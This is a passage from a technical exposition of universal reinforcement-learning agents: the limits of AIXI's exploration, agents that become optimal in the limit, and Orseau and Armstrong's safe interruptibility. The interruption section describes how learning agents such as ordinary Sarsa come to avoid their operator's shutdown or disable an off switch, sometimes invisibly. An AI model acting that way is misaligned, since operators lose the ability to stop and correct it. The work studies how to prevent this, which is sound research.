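The agent must therefore leave for a last time. Let t₀ be a step after it has returned from that detour. A second environment behaves like μ until t₀, but from then on leaving gives reward 1, as does every action afterwards. The agent has the same history in both environments, so it keeps staying and receives 0.5 at each step, while the optimal value is 1. The gap is 0.5 at every step after t₀, so the average gap tends to 0.5 instead of 0, and the agent is not even weakly optimal. If the discount weights are computable, so is the second environment, because its program needs only the rules of μ and the number t₀.

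Orseau named this the "good enough effect". *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper on a software demonstration of such agents, says the agent eventually decides that its current policy is good enough and that the expected payoff does not justify further exploration. Genewein and colleagues similarly describe AIXI as naturally stopping its exploration once it is certain enough. In the numerical example, the agent stops exploring when there is still about a 1% chance that it is missing half the attainable reward.

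A better prior would not solve the problem, although *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* blames bad priors for AIXI's failure to converge. The proof above uses only the fact that w is positive. Changing the prior changes t₀, and therefore the environment in which the agent fails, but such an environment always exists.

The theorem is consistent with Hutter's result that a Bayes-optimal agent is self-optimising whenever any policy is, because that result requires the other policy to do well from the histories that the Bayesian agent produces. Leike calls the result a source of great confusion because its original statement is not explicit about which histories it concerns. Weakly optimal agents do exist for deterministic computable environments, but Lattimore and Hutter point out that theirs cannot meet this requirement. It succeeds only when it has chosen its actions itself. If it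 took over late from an agent that had explored too little, it would still have to do the missing exploration.

AIXI calculates correctly in the example, since by its own probabilities any choice other than to stop testing would lower its expected value. Orseau's later paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), concludes that AIXI's behaviour can be suboptimal in a certain sense but is "still the most rational one". Cohen and colleagues also find it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring, because exploration can destroy it. The theorem shows that maximising expected reward does not make an agent explore enough to become optimal in every environment.

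### Three limits on any agent

To become optimal in every computable environment, an agent has to keep exploring forever, because an environment can always change after the last test. Leike adds that each round of exploration has to last an entire effective horizon, since a shorter one may end before the reward arrives. But the agent must also spend nearly all its time collecting reward, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent sometimes cannot meet both requirements. Their three results concern the class of deterministic computable environments.

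| What no policy can achieve | Policies covered | Discount weights |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimality | All deterministic policies, computable or not | Any computable weights |
| Weak optimality | Computable deterministic policies | Any weights |
| Weak optimality | All deterministic policies, computable or not | 1/(k(k + 1)) at step k |

#### Strong optimality

Suppose an environment μ has two actions, "up" with a reward of 0.5 and "down" with a reward of 0. The best policy always plays "up" and has a value of 0.5. Assume that a deterministic policy π is strongly optimal, and let γ be 0.9.

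Suppose π plays down three times in a row. Those three steps carry 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of the discount weight. At the start of the run, the value of π is therefore at most 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.36. A strongly optimal policy can fall this far short of 0.5 only finitely often, so there is a step T after which π never plays down three times in a row.

A second environment ν is identical to μ before T. From T on, up still pays 0.5 and down pays 0 until the agent plays down three times in a row. The third down and every later down pay 1. Because π never makes such a run after T, it has the same history in ν as in μ and never finds the reward, so its value stays at or below 0.5. A policy that always plays down receives 0 for two steps and then 1 forever, for a value of 0.9² = 0.81. The gap is at least 0.31 at every step after T, so π is not strongly optimal.

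For other discount weights, Lattimore and Hutter replace the run of three with a run long enough to carry a quarter of the weight, which makes the gap at least 1/4. The proof requires the discount weights to be computable, because otherwise a program for ν might be unable to compute how long the run has to be. π need not be computable, because the program for ν only has to contain the number T, not calculate it from π. Lattimore and Hutter think it likely that strongly optimal policies exist for some uncomputable discount weights, though probably only for unrealistic ones.

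#### Computable policies

The proof of the second theorem uses the environment described earlier, which runs the agent's own program and gives a reward of 1 only for the action the program does not choose. The gap is 1 at every step, so the average gap is also 1, which rules out weak optimality too. This argument works for any discounting, but only if the policy is computable.

A small change to the environment extends the result to any randomised policy whose action probabilities a program can calculate to any desired accuracy, a case that Lattimore and Hutter left open. With two actions, at least one has a probability of no more than 0.5. The environment refines its estimates of the probabilities until they show that one action's probability is below 0.6, then gives a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the other. (It cannot always find the less likely action, because estimates may never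 show which of two nearly equal numbers is smaller.) The policy's value is then at most 0.6, while the optimal value is 1.

The theorem is less damaging than it sounds because the hostile environment is roughly as complex as the policy it defeats, and Lattimore and Hutter note that the world does not generally seem to be adversarial in this way. An exception is an environment that contains another learning agent, since each agent might need to keep becoming more complex than the other indefinitely. Weak optimality also requires only a low degree of uncomputability. In *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent that is limit computable.

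#### Agents with a growing horizon

With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), half the discount weight remaining at step t falls on the next t steps and half on everything later. At step 1,000, for example, the next thousand steps carry as much weight as all later steps combined. A test that covers a fixed share of the agent's horizon must therefore take up a fixed share of the agent's life so far.

In the environment μ for this proof, up pays 1/2 and down pays 1/4. Assume that a deterministic policy π is weakly optimal, and call the stretch from step t to step 2t a long run if π plays down at every step in it. During the first half of a long run, the down steps still to come carry at least a quarter of the weight, and each earns 1/4 less than up would, so the gap is at least 1/16. This first half lasts t/2 steps, which is a quarter of all steps up to 2t, so the average gap at step 2t is at least 1/64.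 If there were infinitely many long runs, the average gap would be at least 1/64 infinitely often and could not go to 0, as weak optimality requires. Therefore π makes only finitely many long runs.

As in the proof about strong optimality, a second environment ν is identical to μ until some step T after π's last long run of down. From then on, down still gives a reward of 1/4 until the agent completes a long run of it, after which every down gives a reward of 1. The policy π never completes such a run, so its value is at most 1/2. Playing down from step t onward gives 1/4 until step 2t and 1 after that, for a value of about ½ × ¼ + ½ × 1 = 5/8. The gap is therefore at least about 1/8 at every late step, so the average gap cannot go to 0.

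This proof depends on the horizon and does not require π to be computable. Under geometric discounting, the necessary run has a fixed length, so an agent can test less and less often and still learn what it needs. Lattimore and Hutter expected their argument to extend to other discount weights whose horizon grows as fast as the agent's age. Leike's thesis credits Lattimore with proving the general condition in 2013, that a deterministic policy can be weakly optimal only if the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

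### What randomness changes

Lattimore and Hutter state in their abstract that no agent can be strongly optimal. But they define a policy as a function that returns a single action for each history, which excludes policies that choose actions at random. Leike emphasises that the theorems on strong optimality and on growing horizons hold only for deterministic policies.

When a deterministic policy is about to play down three times, its value already reflects all the reward it will lose during the run. The value of a randomised policy is an average over everything it might do, so an unlikely run hardly lowers it. Suppose that in the up/down environment a policy plays down with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, independently of its earlier choices. This probability is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. The gap between the policy's value and the optimal value is about half as large and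 goes to 0. But the probability of three consecutive downs starting at step t is about 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the policy makes infinitely many runs of three with probability 1. Since the runs never stop, there is no step T from which to construct the proof's second environment. If a run does unlock the reward, the policy can switch to playing down for good.

The policy has to make a fresh random choice at every step. If it drew once and then committed to three downs, its value would drop by about 0.1 after the first down, and this would happen infinitely often. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses such fresh choices to build an agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, as long as its horizon stays bounded.

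Fresh random choices also defeat the construction for growing horizons. For each k ≥ 2, a policy can start playing down at step 2^k and stop at each later step with probability (ln k)/2^k. The run lasts until step 2^(k+1) with probability about 1/k, so the policy completes infinitely many long runs. Yet at any point in a run, the expected number of remaining steps is at most about 2^k/ln k, a share of the horizon that shrinks to zero, though very slowly. This policy succeeds in one pair of environments. To succeed in the whole class, an agent also needs a way to choose among infinitely many possible tests.

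## Agents that do become optimal in the limit

AIXI does not become optimal in the limit because it stops exploring. The obvious fix is an agent that explores forever but spends almost none of its time doing so. Lattimore and Hutter defined one in 2011. It uses a list of possible environments instead of a prior. Orseau and Armstrong later adapted it for their result on interruption.

### The first-consistent-model agent

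The agent works from a numbered list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … of all deterministic computable environments. At each step t it does the following:

1. It finds the first environment on the list that agrees with every observation and reward in the history. This is its current model.
2. With probability 1/t, it starts a burst of exploration that lasts about log t steps.
3. During a burst it picks every action at random, with equal probabilities. At all other times it takes the action that is optimal in its current model.

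If the list runs from simple environments to complex ones, Lattimore and Hutter expect the agent to behave much like AIXI between bursts. With natural logarithms, the agent starts only about 14 bursts in its first million steps, and together they take up about 95 steps.

The up/down world, in which three downs in a row unlock a lasting reward of 1, shows why the agent needs the bursts. If a simpler environment without the hidden reward comes earlier on the list, the agent adopts that model and plays up, which can never produce evidence against the model. But a burst of three or more steps has a 1/8 chance of beginning with three downs, and the agent never stops starting bursts, so it eventually finds the reward.

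Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under geometric discounting, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

### Two lemmas

The proof depends on two facts about value. V(π, μ) is the value of policy π in environment μ from the current history, and H(ε) is the effective horizon that leaves out a share ε of the discount weight.

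The approximation lemma concerns two deterministic policies, π₁ and π₂, and two deterministic environments, μ₁ and μ₂. If π₁ in μ₁ produces the same history over the next H(ε) steps as π₂ in μ₂, then V(π₁, μ₁) and V(π₂, μ₂) differ by at most ε. Lattimore and Hutter proved this for two policies in a single environment, and Orseau and Armstrong extended it to two environments.

The separation lemma links costly mistakes to evidence. Let μ be the true environment and ν a model that fits the history so far, and let π_μ and π_ν be their optimal policies. If acting on the model costs more than ε, that is, if

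V(π_μ, μ) − V(π_ν, μ) > ε

then following at least one of the two policies will produce an observation or reward that contradicts ν within H(ε/2) steps.

For the proof, compare the value of π_ν in the model with its value in the true environment. If the model overstates this value by more than ε/2, the approximation lemma implies that π_ν cannot produce the same history in both environments for H(ε/2) steps, so following π_ν refutes the model. If the model does not overstate it by that much, then

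V(π_μ, μ) > V(π_ν, μ) + ε ≥ V(π_ν, ν) + ε/2 ≥ V(π_μ, ν) + ε/2

where the last step holds because no policy does better in ν than π_ν. The value of π_μ is then more than ε/2 higher in the true environment than in the model, and following π_μ refutes the model.

Lattimore and Hutter originally claimed that following the truly optimal policy, π_μ, is always enough to expose a wrong model. In one counterexample, action a gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments, while action b gives 0 in the true environment but 1 in the model. π_μ always plays a, so it never contradicts the model, even though acting on the model loses 0.5 in reward. Playing b once exposes the error. Orseau and Armstrong's corrected lemma covers this case, and the theorem still holds because a random burst of exploration can follow either π_μ or the policy that is optimal in the model. Over-optimistic models are easier to expose,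 since the agent tests them by acting on them. The model in the up/down example is too pessimistic, so only exploration can expose it. The lemma guarantees a contradiction within 18 steps in that example, though three are enough.

### Why the agent is weakly optimal

The agent changes its model only finitely often. It permanently discards a model once an observation contradicts it, so it only moves down its list. It never moves past the true environment, because no observation contradicts that. From some step on, it therefore keeps a single model ν, which may differ from the true environment and is guaranteed only to be consistent with everything the agent ever observes.

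Suppose the average loss from acting on ν did not go to zero. Then for some ε > 0 there are infinitely many n for which more than εn of the first n steps are high-loss steps, meaning steps where acting on ν loses more than ε. At least about εn/2 of these high-loss steps fall between step εn/2 and step n, and the agent starts a burst at each with probability at least 1/n. Each such stretch therefore adds at least about ε/2 to the expected number of bursts that start at high-loss steps. Infinitely many of these stretches don't overlap, so with probability 1 infinitely many bursts start at high-loss steps.

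By the separation lemma, at every step where acting on ν is substantially suboptimal, some run of H(ε/2) actions would refute ν. Under geometric discounting the length of this run does not depend on t, but the bursts keep getting longer, so from some point on every burst is long enough to contain it. With two actions, a burst begins with the right run with probability at least 2^−H(ε/2). This bound may be tiny, but it is the same for every burst, so over infinitely many bursts the agent is certain to take the right run eventually. That would refute ν, which contradicts ν being the agent's final model. Acting on ν must therefore be optimal on average.

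It remains to show that the bursts do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter draw all the random numbers before the agent starts, so the timing of each burst is fixed in advance. With γ = 0.9, the approximation lemma implies that a burst can lower the agent's value by more than 0.01 only while it is in progress or less than 44 steps away. This applies to about 700 of the first million steps, or 0.07%, and the share goes to zero over time. The same argument works for any margin in place of 0.01, so the average gap goes to zero.

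Lattimore and Hutter use random numbers for convenience, and they sketch a deterministic version of the agent that replaces them with fixed sequences passing every effective test of randomness. They also expect the proof to extend to horizons that grow no faster than log t.

The theorem gives no useful bound on how long learning takes. If the hidden reward needed ten downs in a row instead of three, someone who flipped a coin for every move would need about 2,000 moves, on average, to reach it. The agent would take about 10²⁸ steps to make that many random moves. Lattimore and Hutter concede that in practice people usually care about behaviour long before the limit.

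### Why single random actions are not enough

A common way to make a learning program explore is to replace its chosen action, now and then, with a single random one. If the agent did this with probability 1/t at step t, it would still take infinitely many random actions, but it would almost never take several in a row. In the up/down world, the probability of three successive downs starting at step t would be

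1/(2t) × 1/(2(t + 1)) × 1/(2(t + 2))

and these probabilities add up to 1/32 over the agent's whole infinite life. It would have at most about a 3% chance of ever finding the reward.

Lattimore and Hutter conclude that an agent needs bursts of exploration. More precisely, it needs exploratory runs of every length, infinitely often, and it can get them by deciding at each step whether to act randomly, provided the probability of doing so falls slowly enough. If that probability is 1/√t at step t, runs of three eventually stop, because the chance of such a run falls as t^(−3/2), which has a finite sum. A probability of 1/log t is high enough for runs of any fixed length to keep occurring, because every power of log t grows more slowly than t, so the chances have an infinite sum.

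But no such timetable makes the agent strongly optimal. Suppose that down can unlock a lasting reward of 1 only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probability that a burst covers step 2^k falls roughly as k/2^k, and these probabilities have a finite sum, so the agent may miss every opportunity. Its value is then far below the optimum shortly before each of these steps, though these periods make up a vanishing share of all steps. Cohen and colleagues make the same objection to single random actions. If the probability of a random action falls as 1/t, the agent may never learn about events that become visible only once every 2^t steps. If the probability falls more slowly, the agent may still miss even rarer events.

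### Worlds with chance

The first-consistent-model agent fails in noisy environments for a more basic reason. A model in which every response is equally likely is consistent with any history, so if it came first on the list, the agent would keep it forever. Agents designed for noisy environments instead give each environment a weight and update the weights by Bayes' rule, as AIXI does, and they differ mainly in how they explore.

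| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Acts for a while as if a randomly drawn environment were real | Optimal in mean, but not strongly optimal | The true environment has positive weight |
| BayesExp | Seeks information for a whole horizon when there is enough to learn | Weakly optimal | Horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Inq | Decides afresh at each step whether to seek information | Strongly optimal | Bounded horizon, prior with finite entropy |
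| Self-AIXI | Does not explore for its own sake | Approaches AIXI in expectation | Its own policy is among its hypotheses, plus a technical condition |
| AIQI | Takes single random actions at a constant rate | Strongly optimal to within ε | The truth about its own returns is among its hypotheses |

### Thompson sampling

In 1933 William Thompson proposed choosing between options with unknown payoffs by picking one hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acting as if it were true. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to whole environments. The agent draws an environment according to the current probabilities, follows that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon, and then draws again.

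Thompson sampling works in the example where a Bayes-optimal agent never tests action 1 again after it fails at step 100, even though that agent still gives a later unlocking a probability of 1/103. An agent using Thompson sampling draws an environment where the reward unlocks later about once in every hundred draws, and it then tests action 1 when doing so is optimal in that environment. If the reward unlocks at step 150, the agent finds it after roughly a hundred draws, or thousands of steps.

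Leike and colleagues prove that the agent's expected gap goes to zero in every environment of any countable class that it gives positive weight, noisy ones included. The true environment μ never loses its weight, so the agent keeps drawing it and keeps following π_μ. Any other environment ρ (rho) that keeps its weight is also drawn repeatedly, so the agent keeps following π_ρ as well. Since the agent has tested both policies, ρ and μ must come to agree closely about the value of each. If they agree to within a small margin β, then

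V(π_μ, μ) ≤ V(π_μ, ρ) + β ≤ V(π_ρ, ρ) + β ≤ V(π_ρ, μ) + 2β

and acting on ρ costs at most 2β in the real world. The reasoning resembles that of the separation lemma, with near agreement in place of exact agreement.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent commits to each environment it draws. In Leike and colleagues' counterexample, a test takes two steps and gives no reward unless a path has been unlocked. After the first step the best course is to turn back, but the agent carries out its plan and loses (γ − γ²)/2 in value, or 0.045 with γ = 0.9. It makes this mistake infinitely often. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing a new environment at every step would solve the problem, given strong assumptions about discounting. They leave open whether the agent is weakly optimal, though Cohen and colleagues say it is.

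Thompson sampling can also be wasteful. Suppose one of 101 slot-machine arms is known to pay 0.95 each time, and exactly one of the other hundred pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. With γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent chooses the arm that pays 0.95. Thompson sampling tries about fifty arms on average before it finds the best one.

### Exploring for information

An agent can instead measure how much it stands to learn. The information gain from a stretch of experience is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's weights after it and before it:

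Σ w(ν | after) log [w(ν | after) / w(ν | before)]

If two environments have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a test settles which is real, the agent gains 0.32 bits of information if it is the first and 2.32 bits if it is the second. The expected gain is 0.72 bits, which is the entropy of the weights, a measure of the agent's total uncertainty. In general, the total an agent can expect to learn is at most the entropy of its prior. The usual weights 2^−K(ν) have infinite entropy, so Cohen and colleagues use weights proportional to 2^−(1+ε)K(ν), which fall slightly faster and have finite entropy.

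BayesExp normally acts like AIXI. When the expected information gain from exploring exceeds a threshold that falls towards zero over time, it follows the plan with the highest expected gain for a whole effective horizon. Because the total gain is finite, these exploratory periods become rarer, and between them the agent predicts the effects of all courses of action fairly well, including those it does not take. Thompson sampling may not achieve this, because it tests only policies that are optimal in some environment it considers possible. BayesExp is weakly optimal in all computable environments, including noisy ones. It is not strongly optimal, because it can lose most of a horizon's reward in each exploratory period.

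Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, removes the commitment. Cohen and colleagues call a plan that maximises expected information gain over m steps an expedition. At every step Inq considers expeditions of every length, both new ones and ones that it could have begun a few steps earlier. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

ρ = min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain}

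where η (eta) is a positive constant. Otherwise it takes the action that AIXI would take. The first term in the brackets keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. To finish an expedition of m steps, Inq has to choose it m times in a row, which happens with probability ρ^m. For three steps ρ is at most 1/36, so the agent completes such an expedition at most about once in 47,000 attempts.

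These odds are high enough for Inq to become optimal in the limit. Whenever an expedition of length m has an expected information gain of G, Inq completes it with probability ρ^m, so it expects to gain at least ρ^m × G. Since ρ is at most ηG, this is at least ρ^(m+1)/η. The total gain is finite, so ρ must go to zero for every m, which can happen only if the expected information gain also goes to zero. Eventually, Inq would learn little from any plan of a fixed length, which means that its predictions are nearly right for every such plan. It can then pick a nearly optimal course, and since it hardly ever explores, its value converges to the optimal value with probability 1.

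This is strong asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter proved impossible for deterministic policies. Their theorem does not cover Inq because Inq makes a fresh random choice at every step, so its value hardly drops when it begins an expedition. Unlike AIXI, Inq also cannot stop exploring too early. In the up/down world, the environments with a later unlocking keep their weight as long as Inq plays up, so the expected information gain stays above some fixed level. The probability of an expedition therefore also stays above some fixed level, and only testing lowers it.

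Cohen and colleagues' proof requires a bounded horizon, which geometric discounting provides. If the horizon kept growing, it might grow faster than the agent could learn to predict that far ahead. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

They also tested computable approximations in small grid worlds in which one cell gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 on each visit. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling did about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid, but Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling on a 20 × 20 grid. The agents could plan only six steps ahead, so when Thompson sampling drew a world whose reward lay further away, it wandered at random. The difference on the larger grid may be due as much to this short planning limit as to the methods.

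### Agents that predict themselves

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) replaces most of AIXI's planning with learning. Besides its mixture of environments, the paper's agent, Self-AIXI, has a weighted mixture of policies that it uses to predict its own future actions. It estimates the value of taking each available action now and then behaving as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It then updates its prediction of itself based on the action it chose, so small improvements accumulate.

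Self-AIXI converges to AIXI in expectation, under certain conditions. It therefore shares AIXI's failures, including the tendency to settle for a policy that is good enough. Catt and colleagues aimed for convergence to AIXI because they consider asymptotic optimality too strong a requirement. Their proof assumes that the agent's expected shortfall relative to AIXI after the worst possible next action is less than 1/γ times its shortfall after the action it takes. With γ = 0.9, the first shortfall can be at most about 11% larger than the second. They conjecture that the assumption holds except in exotic cases, but Kim and Lee, following a criticism by Cole Wyeth, regard it as unjustified.

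Self-prediction also requires a grain of truth, which means that the agent must give positive weight to the true hypothesis. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the convergence results depend crucially on this condition. It is easy to meet for environments by including all computable ones, but hard to meet for policies, because Self-AIXI's policy depends on its whole mixture of policies and is usually more complex than any policy in it. For example, a mixture of only computable policies leaves out Self-AIXI's own policy, which is uncomputable.

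A reflective oracle solves the problem. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids paradox by answering at random in borderline cases. An agent that reasons with the oracle can then belong to the class of policies that use it. Leike constructed a reflective oracle that is limit computable, which makes it no harder to compute than the halting problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies the idea to Self-AIXI.

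### AIQI, an agent without a world model

All the agents described so far model their environment. In February 2026 Kim and Lee introduced AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), the first agent with a comparable guarantee that has no such model. It predicts only its own returns, where a return is the discounted sum of rewards over the next H steps. For each action, it predicts the return from taking that action now and then continuing as usual. With a small constant probability τ (tau) it picks an action at random; otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected return.

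AIQI learns to predict returns from a record that includes its past returns, much as Solomonoff's method learns to predict a sequence. Each return is known only H steps later, so the most recent ones are always missing. Kim and Lee therefore enter a return only at every Nth step, with N larger than H, and round it down to one of M levels. They rotate through N predictors, each with returns entered at different steps, so that at every step one predictor is due to predict and all its earlier returns are known.

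AIQI also needs a grain of truth, meaning that each predictor's hypotheses must include the true distribution of the returns AIQI will obtain. That distribution depends on AIQI's policy, which in turn depends on the predictors. A reflective oracle again provides a class of hypotheses that meets this condition, if the environment also belongs to the class that the oracle can handle.

Kim and Lee prove that for any margin ε above zero, one can set the parameters so that AIQI's gap eventually stays within ε, with probability 1. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, their formulas allow τ = 0.001, M = 1,000, H = 66 and N = 104. The proof has two parts:

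- The predicted returns converge to the true ones. Because AIQI never stops taking random actions, this holds even for actions it would not normally choose. Eventually no single change of action, followed by AIQI's usual behaviour, would gain it more than about 0.006, apart from a prediction error that vanishes with time.
- Small gains from single changes limit the gain from any series of changes. With γ = 0.9 the discounted sum of such gains is at most ten times as large, or 0.06. The proof allows another 0.02 for the remaining prediction error and 0.02 for changes too far ahead to matter, which makes 0.1.

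Single random actions are enough for AIQI because their rate never falls, so runs of random actions of every length keep occurring. But AIQI only comes within a margin ε of the optimum, because an agent that makes one random choice in every thousand steps forever cannot in general be exactly optimal. A smaller margin requires a lower rate and therefore slower learning. Kim and Lee show that Self-AIXI also comes within ε of the optimum, without the disputed assumption, if it takes random actions at a constant rate and the grain-of-truth condition holds.

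AIQI's guarantee covers only histories that AIQI itself produced. If it learns from the record of another policy, it estimates that policy's returns, not its own. Suppose an action yields reward only when a particular second action follows, and the recorded policy seldom took that second action. AIQI will then estimate a low return for the first action, while AIXI could infer from the few successes in the same record that the pair is worth taking.

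## What it means to interrupt a learning agent

If an operator sometimes takes control of an agent, the agent learns from a history that its own policy only partly produced. Orseau and Armstrong use a warehouse robot to illustrate the trouble this can cause. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. Carrying is rightly rewarded more because it is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, which earns the robot 0.

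Carrying therefore yields an average reward of 0.5 per step, or less if we count the unrewarded step of going out. Sorting yields 0.6, so the robot learns to stay inside. The person only wanted to protect it from the rain, but the shutdowns changed the task it was learning. The same loss of reward would give a robot a reason to disable its off switch if it could.

Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to act as if it would never be shut down again. It would then keep going outside, and people could keep fetching it when it rains. Armstrong had suggested in 2015 that designers give an agent compensatory rewards to cancel the bias an interruption causes.

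A cruder approach is to delete every episode that contains an interruption. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short note that Orseau and Armstrong cite, gives a counterexample. An agent begins each episode by choosing action *a* or *b*. With γ = 0.9, *b* is worth 0.45 and *a* is worth 0.3. Action *a* leads randomly to a good state or a bad one, and the operator interrupts the agent whenever it reaches the bad state. Once those episodes are deleted, *a* appears always to lead to the good state, and its estimated value rises to 0.6. The agent therefore switches to *a* and ends up in the bad state more often than before.

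### Interruptions as part of the agent

Orseau and Armstrong's own remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary, forced change in the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment, without altering the rewards or the record. The history then looks as if the robot had decided to stop. It correctly shows that stopping in the rain earns no reward, and it contains no false evidence about carrying boxes.

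An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I gives a number between 0 and 1 for every history. It might be 1 when the operator has just sent a stop signal, or when a sensor finds that the robot is at the edge of a cliff, and 0 otherwise.
- The interruption policy π_INT chooses the agent's actions during an interruption. It might stop all movement or make the robot step back from the cliff.
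- The cap θ_t (theta) is the highest probability with which an interruption can take effect at step t.

If the agent's base policy is π, its actual behaviour follows the interrupted policy

INT_θ(π)(a | h) = θ_t I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a | h)

where each term such as π(a | h) is the probability of action a after history h. Suppose that the operator has pressed the button, so that I(h) = 1, and that θ_t = 0.9. If the base policy would walk on and the interruption policy stands still, the robot stands still with probability 0.9 and walks on with probability 0.1. The cap is part of the agent's design. It does not describe how often people press the button, only how often a press works.

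A button that always worked could stop the agent from learning. If the operator halted the robot every time it stepped outside, it would never carry a box and never find out that carrying one gives a reward of 1. The cap on the probability that the button works leaves some room for exploration, and the definition of safe interruptibility requires this cap to rise to 1 so that in the limit the button always works.

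For agents in finite Markov decision processes, Orseau and Armstrong give schedules that let interruption approach certainty while the agent keeps exploring forever. In one schedule, the agent explores with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, and the probability that a press works is capped at 1 − 1/√n. After 10,000 visits, the agent explores 1% of the time and a press works 99% of the time. Even if the operator tries to interrupt every visit, the agent explores uninterrupted with probability 1/n, which is often enough for it to keep trying every action forever. Another schedule uses the time t instead of the number of visits, with a cap of 1 − 1/log t. About 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps.

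### The definition of safe interruptibility

An agent that faces interruptions can be optimal in two senses. The task-optimal policy has the highest value if nobody interrupts the agent. The interruption-optimal policy is the base policy that collects the most reward given that the interruptions continue. In the warehouse, an agent following the task-optimal policy goes outside, while one following the interruption-optimal policy stays inside.

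Safe interruptibility is a property of a learning agent, judged by the task-optimal standard. Suppose the agent is subject to interruptions until step t, when they stop for good, so that INT_θ(π) produces its history up to that point. As in asymptotic optimality, the gap between the best attainable value and the value of π should vanish as t grows, but here π is tested on a history produced by INT_θ(π). Orseau and Armstrong call π a strongly asymptotically optimal extension of INT_θ(π) if it meets the strong standard, and a weakly asymptotically optimal extension if it meets only the weak one.

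The base policy π is **safely interruptible**, in the strong or the weak sense, if for every initiation function and every interruption policy there is a sequence of caps θ_t rising to 1 for which π is such an extension of INT_θ(π). Under this definition, interruptions may bias what the agent learns, but the bias has to fade over time.

The task-optimal policy passes this test trivially, because its gap is 0 after any history. But an agent can follow this policy from the start only if it already knows its environment. The interruption-optimal policy can fail even the weak version of the test.

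### A two-state counterexample

Orseau and Armstrong prove this using an environment with two states, s₁ and s₂, and a discount factor of 0.5. In s₁, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to s₂, while action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent in s₁. In s₂, a gives a reward of 1 and b gives 0. The operator interrupts the agent only in s₂, where the interruption policy is to take b.

Without interruptions, always playing a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. (These are plain discounted sums, and half of each gives the value on the normalised scale.) With interruptions, the first a still pays 1, but the next reward is 1 only with probability 1 − θ. Even if nothing went wrong after that, the total would be

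1 + 0.5 × (1 − θ) + 0.5 = 2 − 0.5θ

which is 1.75 for θ = 0.5 and less for any higher cap. Later interruptions reduce the value further. An agent that always plays b in s₁ never reaches s₂, so it gets 0.9 at every step, for a value of 1.8.

| Policy | Value without interruptions | Value with a cap of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Always play a | 2 | Less than 1.75 |
| Always play b in s₁ | 1.8 | 1.8 |

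The interruption-optimal policy therefore stays in s₁. Its gap is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 at every step, so the average gap never shrinks and the policy is not safely interruptible in either sense. The agent gives up a tenth of its reward to avoid the only state where the operator can interrupt it, so the operator never interrupts it and would see no sign of resistance.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

A designer could train an agent without interruptions and add the button afterwards. The harder case is an agent that keeps learning while people interrupt it, and there the outcome depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods for finite Markov decision processes, differ in a single term. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of which is the discounted reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then carries on. After each step, both move the estimate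 for the last action part of the way towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over all actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. Q-learning can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one, which makes it an off-policy method. Sarsa is on-policy because it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including any interruptions.

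Suppose a learner in the two-state environment already has the right estimates for the task, which are 2 for action a in either state, 1.9 for action b in s₁ and 1 for action b in s₂. It plays a in s₁, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in s₂, where the operator forces it to play b.

Q-learning's target for a in s₁ is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because it uses the highest estimate in s₂, which is 2, whatever the agent does there. The estimate for a therefore doesn't change, and the agent still prefers a. The forced action does no harm either, because the agent correctly learns from it that b gives no reward in s₂.

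Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, because the next action was b. With θ = 0.9 this happens nine times in ten, so the average target is 1.55. The estimate for a in s₁ falls below 1.9, and the agent switches to b. The estimate for b then falls too, but only to 1.8, while the estimate for a is at most 1.55, so Sarsa has learned to avoid interruption.

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by having the agent draw a′ from its base policy when it updates the table, even if the operator forced it to take a different action. They call this version Safe Sarsa. In the example, the base policy would play a in s₂, so the target is 2 again.

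Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible in the strong sense and that ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense. The positive proofs work because the values to which the estimates converge do not depend on the cap θ. These proofs assume finitely many states, a way to get from any state to any other, and enough exploration under interruption. Their theorem about universal agents drops the first two assumptions and establishes safe interruptibility in the weak sense.

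### Several agents

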